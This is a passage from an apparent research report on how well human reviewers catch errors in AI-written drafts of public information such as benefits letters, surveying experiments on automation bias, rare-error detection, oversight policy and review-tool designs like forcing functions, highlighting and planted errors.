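If the AI makes a fifth as many mistakes, this reviewer spends eight fewer minutes on each draft, but the public gets exactly as many wrong answers as before. Quality improves only when the error rate drops below the threshold and checking stops. The number of wrong answers stays constant because of Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find mistakes, and it would change under different assumptions. The advice to make drafts easier to check, for example by showing the source passage beside each claim, depends less on those assumptions, because easier checking means that fewer mistakes get through.

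In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes a draft, but the net loss is 33.5 minutes once other people have dealt with the extra mistakes. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about seven minutes. Lijo also finds that trusting the AI too much never makes a review take longer or leave fewer errors. This holds however detection improves with time spent reviewing, so it is probably the model's safest prediction. In this model, automation bias means acting on an error rate lower than the true one.

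People can also distrust a machine that is right, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. A reviewer with this tendency changes drafts that were already correct, which raises f.

#### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

Psychologists have studied for two decades how people search for things that are rarely there. The experiments below used letters, luggage and medical images, not AI-written text, but they are the closest available evidence on how rarity affects people who check for errors.

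In a 2005 experiment summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a steeper drop among people playing a baggage-screening game, who spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The 27% figure matters for a benefits office because a total error rate of 2% can consist of dozens of different rare mistakes. An adviser might see a wrong rule for foster carers, for example, once in several thousand drafts. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

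Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Their threshold for reporting a target rose sharply, by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, so they missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms. Small studies tended to report the most extreme results, so the true average shift may be smaller. The shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Office reviewers rarely get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate how much their threshold rises.

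In the remaining-error formula, d and f should therefore fall together. The example with 2% of drafts wrong, in which review added 38 errors, may overstate the harm. Suppose the reviewer is just as able but wants stronger evidence before changing anything, so false corrections drop from 1% to 0.2%. In the standard statistical model of such decisions, the catch rate then drops from 30% to about 14%. The reviewer fixes 28 drafts and spoils 20, so the number of wrong drafts falls from 200 to 192. Review now reduces errors, but only by eight for every 10,000 drafts that staff are paid to read.

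Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare, and the right remedy depends on the cause. In some experiments, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people get into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" key and respond before they have finished looking. An office might counter that by making approval slower. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays each and asked them after a quarter of the displays whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. If that also applies to reading drafts, slower approval would only give reviewers more time for their minds to wander, and shorter review sessions would be a better remedy.

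#### Attention and practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described much of this problem among people who supervise automatic controls in factories and aircraft. Drawing on earlier studies of vigilance, she concluded that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Managers used to make operators write down the readings to keep them alert, but people can copy out numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer could likewise tick off a checklist for every draft without noticing what the draft says.

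An operator who only watches for years also loses the skill needed to take over. Bainbridge observed that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would never acquire. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies the same argument to AI, because people stay competent to oversee a system by practising the work that the system now does. An adviser who has written hundreds of letters about carers' allowances knows that self-employed people need a separate paragraph, but a new colleague who has only approved drafts may not notice that it is missing.

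Bainbridge's deepest objection was that organisations install a machine because it does the job better than a person, and then ask the person to judge whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". That seems right for a computer making fast control decisions, but it is less convincing for public information, because a reviewer can check a filing deadline by looking it up. The objection is stronger for long answers that combine several rules, where a tired adviser could well be a worse judge than the model.

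Reviewers who have other work to do are at particular risk of missing errors. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on people working with automated systems in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and found that complacency, meaning too little monitoring, occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. They explained both complacency and automation bias as problems of attention, though earlier researchers had mostly treated the two separately. On this account, an adviser who approves drafts between phone calls will probably miss more than one who does nothing else, even if both spend two minutes on each draft. But giving reviewers a single task is monotonous, which makes the lapses that Bainbridge and Dewis and colleagues describe more likely.

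Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short part of every shift. An advice service could similarly have reviewers write some answers from scratch. Bainbridge also expected the most successful automatic systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in. If the same is true of AI-written advice, training reviewers would use up some of the money an office hoped to save by buying the AI.

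### Green's case against oversight rules

If catch rates are low and falling, requiring review may do harm as well as waste time. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Green argues that the requirement still reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt faulty systems they could not otherwise defend. When such a system does harm, its vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to be in control.

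This means that reviewed drafts should also be compared with the letters staff wrote before the AI, whereas the remaining-error formula compares them only with unreviewed drafts. Suppose an office's staff get 4% of letters wrong and the AI gets 10% wrong. The office would not approve the AI on those figures, but it goes ahead because a person will check every letter. At the catch rate used above, review removes about a fifth of the AI's errors and leaves 7.9% of letters wrong, nearly twice the staff's original rate.

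The shift of blame to the reviewer follows from the staffing calculation. The log records the reviewer's name beside every approval, even if each one took 25 seconds. Naito cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person in this position, a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Green's evidence comes largely from algorithms that predict or recommend, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. People may be better at overseeing public information than at the tasks Green surveyed, because an adviser can usually look up an earnings limit, while a judge can't look up what a defendant will do. But reviewers often lack the time to look things up. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green on overseers who have a tight schedule and many cases.

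Green wants institutions to justify their use of an algorithm rather than rely on an individual overseer. An agency would first have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the task and produce empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

Legal scholars who think that oversight can work accept much of this diagnosis, including the danger of false security, but argue that the failures come from missing skills and bad incentives, which institutions can address. One proposal draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, through elections, courts and limited powers. Oversight of AI would likewise assume that overseers may be incompetent, tired or under pressure to approve. An agency would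 have to justify its arrangements in writing. Outside auditors would rotate, so that they did not depend on pleasing one client, and people harmed by a decision could challenge it. Groups would make some decisions, preferably with at least three members so that a majority could outvote one member's mistake.

Supporters of the proposal acknowledge that rotating auditors have less time to learn how a system works and that members of a group can reinforce each other's errors. The proposal also suits audits and appeals better than the daily approval of letters, since no office will assign three people to check a letter about a part-time job. A benefits service would mainly use it to have someone outside the office check how well the reviewers are doing, and to give claimants a way to contest a wrong answer.

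Telling reviewers to be careful is a much weaker remedy. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law doesn't deal adequately with how a system's design and the setting where it is used cause this bias. An adviser who understands automation bias may still have only 25 seconds for the check.

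Green and the defenders of oversight agree that an agency should test its reviewers before relying on them. The value of this depends largely on whether a test can predict how reviewers will perform in daily work. A test in which half the drafts are wrong would be quick and cheap, but visual-search research suggests that it would overstate how many errors reviewers catch in practice. To find out what they catch when 2% of drafts are wrong, the agency would have to test them on mostly correct drafts, for long enough that they get bored, and with interruptions such as phone calls.

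## Experiments on how many AI errors reviewers catch

The closest experiment to such a test was in primary care. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply, and asked them to review and edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the replies contained significant errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of these, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMed Project's summary of the study.

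A doctor writing to a patient has training and responsibilities that an adviser or an editor doesn't, so this is only the closest available evidence for other kinds of public information. But the task is very similar, because in each case a busy professional reads a fluent answer to one person's question and decides whether to send it.

### Doctors checking replies to patients

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not flag urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general remarks about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a diabetes complication that can kill without prompt treatment. Only five of the 20 doctors caught that error.

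Doctors missed the visible typo about as often as the outdated advice and the omission in the reply about the child. Between 13 and 15 of them missed each of the four errors, a difference too small to show which errors are harder to catch. These results suggest that managers shouldn't count on reviewers to catch even a typo.

For each error, 35% to 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent the draft unchanged. At least 13 doctors missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft without correcting the error. A service that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those doctors as careful reviewers.

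Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use, although only one of the 20 had corrected all four errors. Reviewers can't report errors they didn't notice, so a staff survey is a poor way to find out whether review works.

Dangerous drafts were probably more common in the experiment than in a clinic. Four of the experiment's 18 drafts (22%) contained errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a cancer-care study in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since an error such as a typo may do no harm, but if rare errors are easier to miss, doctors would catch fewer of them at work. Biro's team suspected that attention had slipped even at 22%, because most of the drafts were fine. But clinicians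 in the live services that Hu and colleagues cover used only a minority of the drafts, and some dangerous ones are presumably discarded when a doctor writes a reply from scratch.

#### Journalists working with AI scripts

Evidence on journalists is much thinner. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) followed a handful of professional journalists who used AI to turn articles into short news videos. An editor then listed the errors in the videos. The paper reports that AI had introduced four of the six major errors and five of the eight minor ones, and that the journalists had not caught them before filming.

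Many of these were faults of style or content, such as empty dialogue or too few facts. In one script, a character offered to start "training my own railings". When the editor asked whether that was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The reply shows how a reviewer can notice an odd phrase and still leave it in, assuming that the AI is right. These figures don't give a catch rate, because the editor saw only the errors that remained, and nobody knows how many the journalists had already removed.

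### What reviewers miss when no AI is involved

All 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more errors in replies drafted by a colleague. If people miss most errors in any text they check, automation bias may explain little of the result.

Scientific peer review offers a rough baseline. In older experiments, journals sent reviewers manuscripts with deliberate errors, and the reviewers found roughly a quarter to a third of them. That is very close to the doctors' catch rate, even though the peer reviewers had no machine to defer to. The comparison is loose because a manuscript is far longer than a reply to a patient, and its reviewer is mainly asked whether to publish it. One would therefore expect doctors reading a few sentences to do better.

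Peer reviewers also come in at a later stage than people who check AI drafts. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, point out that scientific publishing assumes the author has checked the work before a reviewer sees it. When AI produces more than its user can read, nobody has done that first check. A peer reviewer who misses two thirds of the errors in a manuscript lets through two thirds of those that remained after the author's check, while an adviser with the same catch rate, checking an AI draft that nobody else has read, lets through two thirds of all the errors the system made.

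Omissions seem to be hard for software as well as for people. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through current AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that objected to nearly everything would have scored well. The results also can't be compared directly with the human range, because the planted errors were different.

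### What the "AI" label changes

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) is the closest available evidence on whether professionals correct a machine's mistake less readily than a colleague's, although it concerns grading rather than public information. The researchers recruited 1,339 teachers in Greece and showed each of them one pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Some teachers saw a pupil who had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, and others saw a pupil who had one right and deserved a 2. A list beside the exercise showed which answers were correct. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI system, which separates the effect of AI from the general difficulty of checking.

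They then measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one. When the suggested mark was too harsh, the average distance was 1.39 points if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points if it was labelled as AI's. This difference of 0.20 points is 14% of the average distance under the colleague label. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds and locations, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too generous, the label made no reliable difference.

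The suggested mark was always three points away from the fair one. All the teachers had the list of right and wrong answers, yet even those who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark ended up, on average, nearly 1.5 points from the fair one. With generous marks, the average distance was between 1.8 and 2 points. Most of the shortfall therefore had little to do with AI. But because every teacher saw a suggested mark, the experiment can't show how much of the shortfall came from being drawn towards the suggested 5 and how much from ordinary differences in how teachers grade.

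The extra deference to AI was clear among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. It was close to zero among the others. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the differences are uncertain, but they don't support picking an office's most tech-confident staff as reviewers.

Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the label's effect to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main result. Teachers rated the grader's ability after giving their own mark. The paper also reports that they considered human graders more capable than AI in both situations, so it is hard to see how belief in the AI's ability could have made them defer to it more.

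If the pattern carries over to public information, reviewers would be most likely to leave an AI mistake uncorrected when it makes the rules look stricter than they are. The outdated £180 earnings limit in the earlier example is such a mistake, because the rules allow the woman to earn more. Strict mistakes are also less likely to be discovered later, because the office may contact someone who gets too much money, while a person who turns down a job because of a wrong limit has no reason to suspect a mistake.

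### Reviewers with time and a search engine

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether looking things up helps reviewers catch errors. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each. Every question had two possible answers and came from contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers read a long answer by GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

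GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After sixteen hours of research each, the freelancers were right on 74% without a list and 73% with one, so they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread. Outside experts judged that only about 40% of the points on the lists were likely to send a layperson in a useful direction, which may be why the lists didn't help.

Researching the AI's answers also made people more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the freelancers treated evidence for any claim in an answer as evidence for its conclusion. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. An adviser checking the draft with the £180 limit might confirm that the allowance exists, that it has an earnings limit and that an official page gives £180, and become more confident in the draft after each step.

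A separate group of ten people answered the same questions using web searches but no AI, and scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, although two others did worse than nearly everybody. Ten people are too few to prove anything, but the result is consistent with the idea that seeing an answer first holds back the best reviewers.

These questions were harder to look up than most benefit rules. Recchia and colleagues had adapted many of them so that pasting the question into a search engine wouldn't find the answer, and participants were mostly judging fields they hadn't trained in. Such people would not qualify as reviewers of legal or medical text under the European Commission's guidelines, because they lack relevant knowledge. The study is a better guide to how a general news editor would do checking an AI-written article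 on surgery than to how an adviser would do checking this year's earnings limit.

#### Gains and losses in the same review

An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows how review can lower accuracy even when people catch a fair number of errors. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5, an older model. The researchers picked questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. People scored 55% alone and 71% after the chat, significantly below the model's 75%.

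Each of the 192 participants faced one wrong answer, and 72 of them (38%) ended up with the right one. That figure somewhat overstates how well they caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat. In 40 of the 72, people reached the right answer by drawing out contradictions or piecing together information from the model, so they caught about 21% of the errors by their own efforts.

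The overall score of 71% implies that people also ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions the model got right. These errors have the same effect in the remaining-error formula as false corrections, though they aren't quite the same because people started with a guess of their own. Out of every 100 questions, people ended up right on about nine of the 25 the model got wrong, and wrong on about 13 of the 75 it got right.

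Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong. Their overall score of 73% was no longer reliably below the model's, but it was also not reliably above the other group's 69%. Offering a bonus made no difference.

#### When a wrong explanation is convincing

The idea of showing both sides dates back at least to a summer 2023 experiment, which is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3.5. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half were false. The workers saw each claim either alone or with one of four kinds of help. The table shows the share of claims they judged correctly, split by whether the AI's ordinary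 explanation gave the right verdict.

| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy where the AI explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| AI arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| AI explanation and Wikipedia passages | 87% | 43% |

People given a wrong explanation did worse than guessing, and worse than people who had no help. Overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), but checking a claim took one minute with an explanation and two and a half with passages. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy and speed would choose the explanations and miss that they made people much worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

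Adding the source passages to a wrong explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 43%, but with 16 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. People who had only the passages got 54%. This is a concern for services that put the source next to the AI draft and expect reviewers to compare them. Seeing arguments both for and against made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but 14 points less accurate when it was right. Recchia and colleagues later found a similar benefit without that loss of accuracy, so the trade-off may depend on the task.

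People who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation said a claim about a politician's burial was false, then gave details that confirmed it. Recchia's participants also relied on contradictions. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. If a newer system made a mistake without contradicting itself, reviewers would lack that clue and would have to know the subject or find a reliable source.

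### When adding a person makes the result worse

In this research, reviewers often score lower than the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, nearly all of them before language models were in wide use. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

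When people outperformed the AI, combining the two improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

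Checking government rules may be more like identifying birds. In the test by Liu and colleagues, unhurried volunteers beat the best AI model by about 15 percentage points. But an adviser with two minutes per draft would surely score lower than those volunteers. The models also keep improving, so the human advantage may not last.

Recchia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model at length did worse than those who asked it once or not at all. Many had probably answered what they knew and accepted the model's answers for the rest. This works only as long as people have knowledge that the model lacks. In public services that may remain true for a long time, because an adviser can know that the local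 office has moved or that a claimant's father has gone into hospital.

Recchia and colleagues note that the average loss disappears when the analysis is limited to experiments from 2022 and 2023. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose among set options. In the few where people created something, such as a text or an image, the human-AI combination did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. Reviewing a draft involves both kinds of task, because the reviewer chooses whether to approve it and may rewrite it. Hu and colleagues describe one such case, a comparison of answers to common patient questions involving 13 retina specialists. Answers by an expert working with GPT-4 scored higher for overall quality than those by experts or AI alone.

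#### Reviewers who trust the machine too little

Some professionals lose accuracy by giving AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found this among radiologists, whose performance did not improve on average when they had access to AI predictions. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, so they counted any shared evidence twice. Reading medical images is very different from reading a benefits letter, but few experiments measure so directly how experts weigh AI predictions against their own judgment.

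Contextual information that the AI lacked did help the radiologists. An adviser who can see a claimant's file when the AI can't is in a similar position. The finding also means that the usual advice against automation bias, to be more sceptical of AI, could have made these radiologists less accurate.

### Which way the flaws point

An office that wants to estimate its own catch rate from these experiments needs to know whether they overstate or understate how many errors reviewers catch in practice.

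Small samples don't bias the result, but they make it imprecise. Five of 20 doctors caught the child's ketoacidosis, so by the usual calculation, the true rate among similar doctors could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The small number of errors is a bigger problem. Testing a thousand doctors would give a very precise catch rate for those four drafts, but the rate for a fifth might be quite different. The teacher experiment is large, but it used only one kind of error.

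Frequent errors in these experiments probably make review look better than it is. Of the answers shown to the doctors, 22% were wrong, as were 25% in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues, and every teacher saw a wrong mark. A good AI system in a public service may be wrong in 2% of its drafts. If the visual-search findings carry over to text, reviewers there would catch a smaller share of the errors, but they would also introduce mistakes into fewer correct drafts.

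Planted errors can make reviewers seem better or worse at catching errors than they are in practice. Researchers need errors with a clear right answer, so the task is easier because it leaves out many of the conditional, half-right statements that caused so many of the problems with voting information. But some of the test material was harder to check than anything an office would normally send out. Si and colleagues used claims written to deceive, unlike a benefits draft that is simply wrong.

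Counting only the errors that reviewers catch also favours them, because it leaves out any harm their edits do. The published summaries of the doctors' study give no figure for the 14 other drafts, so readers can't work out whether the doctors' edits did more good than harm overall. In Recchia's chat experiment, where both can be estimated, the harm outweighed the good.

Defenders of review most readily object that participants in these experiments face no real consequences, and some evidence supports them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared experiments on automation bias and reports that much of the strong evidence for it came from online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the outcome. Among experiments in which experts did something close to their real job, three found weak signs of the bias and four found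 none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also supports the objection. On an identification task, cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public.

But stakes and expertise don't fully explain why reviewers miss errors. The practising doctors in Biro's study were doing a version of their own job, and they missed two thirds of the errors. Recchia and colleagues offered their later participants $15 for each correct answer, and accuracy barely improved. Experiments also lack some of the pressures that make people careless at work, such as a queue of waiting callers, and people who know that researchers will examine their answers may try harder than usual.

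A trained adviser with the current rule open and enough time to read it should catch considerably more than one in three wrong dates or amounts. Reviewers probably catch fewer than one in three missing exceptions when the draft is well written and they read it late in a shift, after nearly every earlier draft has been correct.

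## Experiments on organising review so that more errors are caught

How many errors reviewers report depends partly on what they have to do when they find one. Beck and colleagues tested this in *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with corporate emissions reports. Each of the 2,784 participants saw ten tables and marked the figure suggested for each as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the suggestions but presented them as an AI's. About half the participants also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect. The participants were online workers annotating data, so the results are only the closest available evidence for editors and advisers.

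People who had to type corrections accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to reject figures, whether right or wrong.

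Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group only flag errors and another correct them, but they didn't test this.

Whether participants caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on the typing. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a particular accounting rule, and just 21% of people accepted it. An adviser who doesn't know the rules for self-employed carers could similarly miss an error or reject correct information.

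Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. But the sceptics also rejected more correct figures. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so objecting readily helped people score well. In an office where 2% of drafts are wrong, reviewers who object as readily could spoil more drafts than they fix.

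Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because the bonus was small or people were already doing their best. Money did help in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where people with money at stake overrode the AI more often and gave more correct answers. Participants in that study declined to judge about 35% of the time without AI advice. With advice, they declined 1% of the time, or 7% when money was at stake. An office could add a "not sure" button that passes a draft to a specialist, but reviewers probably wouldn't press it often.

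### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If seeing an answer first pulls reviewers towards it, one remedy is a "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes them think before they see it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these designs, including one where people decided first and one where they had to wait for the AI's suggestion. In the experiment, 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The simulated AI picked the right ingredient for 75% of the meals.

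| How people worked | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 49% | 42% |
| With the AI's suggestion and explanation | 8% | 56% |
| With a forcing design | 27% | 57% |

Forcing designs reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that their accuracy on those questions was about 67% with forcing and 72% without. On these rough figures, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if the AI's errors were dangerous.

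People found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so staff voting on review software could easily choose a worse design.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, gives less support to having reviewers form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Clinicians scored 82% on diagnostic cases when they did this and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored reliably higher, by 8.9 points, when they saw the AI's opinion first. The AI alone scored 87% and clinicians without it 75%, so forming their own opinion first may have lowered their scores. Diagnosis is quite different from checking a benefits letter, but the same could happen to an adviser who starts from last year's rule.

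Deciding first also does not stop people from being drawn to the AI's answer afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed a case, saw the AI's recommendation and then assessed the case again. On average, they moved about halfway towards the recommendation, and the AI influenced them more under time pressure.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes another approach, in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a person approves the final choice without the AI's influence. In a comparison based on more than 50,000 human choices, this approach did better than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when people were no more accurate than a coin flip. The paper's explanation is that people are poor at telling good advice from bad and, overall, rely on AI too little.

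An advice service could use part of this idea without writing every letter twice. The adviser would look up the earnings limit and the reporting deadline, enter them in a form and only then open the draft. Software could compare the two sets of figures and show any differences. This would catch the £180 limit from the earlier example if the adviser had the current rule. It would take staff time, because the adviser would do some of the work that the AI was supposed to save.

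Other forcing designs require less effort from the reviewer. In one of the two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with AI suggestions. Showing them only part of the explanation for a suggestion made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

Making people click "approve" is much weaker. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) surveyed 63 people who had spent about 15 minutes with a research tool that required their approval at several stages. Of these, 35% reported high trust in its AI summaries without further human checking. People who expected the tool to save them more time tended to report more of this trust. The survey didn't measure whether respondents checked the summaries.

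### Links to sources and highlighted passages

Review software can also show people where to look. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a model coloured the key facts in a question and the parts of its answer that used them. In a test with 63 users, the colouring cut the average time to check an answer from 62 seconds to 47. Users became better at recognising right answers, but they also found wrong answers more convincing.

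The facts in this experiment were in the question itself, so it only approximates linking a benefits letter to a web page. The danger probably applies to such links too, because a link to an outdated page would seem to confirm the £180 limit. The adviser still has to check the page's date and read the text around the linked passage for exceptions.

Highlighting doubtful sentences has given better results. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, gave 12 people in Japan AI-written answers about fictional company documents. Many of the answers contained planted errors. Participants had up to five minutes per answer to complete a three-question quiz and could open the original documents.

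| What people saw | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78% |
| Doubtful sentences in one colour | 84% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Different colours, with short explanations | 87% |

Each kind of highlighting was clearly better than none, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. People took about 11% longer with two colours than with one. Participants ranked the version with explanations most useful, but they opened the documents about nine times per 20 answers with explanations, compared with 12 without them, perhaps because some treated an explanation as a substitute for the source.

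The highlights were unusually accurate. GPT-5, which had also written the answers, highlighted every sentence with a planted error and 19 of the 501 correct ones, so the main experiment couldn't show what happens to errors left unhighlighted. In a follow-up, Kamei and colleagues deliberately gave wrong labels to half of another 20 answers. Quiz accuracy was 79% on those and 90% on the rest. The two halves used different questions and everyone did them last, so this is tentative evidence that bad highlights can cancel out the benefit.

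Detectors do miss errors in larger tests. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), one detector found at least part of 74.9% of 10,066 passages that people had marked as false. GPT-5.4 classed 64% of the misses as mistakes in the human marking. With those excluded, the detector still missed about 11%, often because a passage generalised too far or added an unsupported detail.

Some highlighting tools mark text as doubtful when a model gives different answers on repeated attempts. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that this method gives the lowest doubt scores to confident fabrications, which the model repeats every time, and that readers may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. A model that learned the £180 limit from years of web pages would probably repeat it each time, so the most important mistake in the draft would not be highlighted.

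### Planting errors in the queue

Managers can plant deliberately wrong drafts in a reviewer's queue to keep the reviewer alert and measure their catch rate. The software would have to remove these drafts before release. If 2% of real drafts are wrong and one draft in every 20 is planted, reviewers will see errors in about 7% of what they read. Judging by the visual-search research, that should make them more willing to report a problem, which would increase both catches and false corrections.

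Beck and colleagues tested something similar with their data annotators. The first three suggested figures were all wrong for some participants and all correct for others, but this made no difference to how well they checked the next seven. This suggests that a short warm-up exercise may not help. It is weaker evidence against planting errors throughout the day and telling reviewers what they missed, since reviewers learn nothing from an error they don't notice unless they are told about it. Beck and colleagues propose spreading planted items through the task in future experiments.

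Planted errors give a firmer measure of how many errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 30 of 100, the true rate for similar errors is probably between about 21% and 40%. But it is hard to choose planted errors that resemble real ones. The errors in Litvak's first test of AI reviewers were so basic that the models found almost all of them. Litvak made the test harder partly by deleting information. An office that plants only typos and wrong dates could likewise get a misleadingly high catch rate, which wouldn't show whether its reviewers notice missing exceptions.

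### Automated checkers and their shared mistakes

The EU's guidelines don't accept a second AI system in place of human review, but a person can use one to find problems. In Litvak's final test, pooling all the systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93 out of 100. Running the same model three times caught no more errors, so the improvement came from using different systems.

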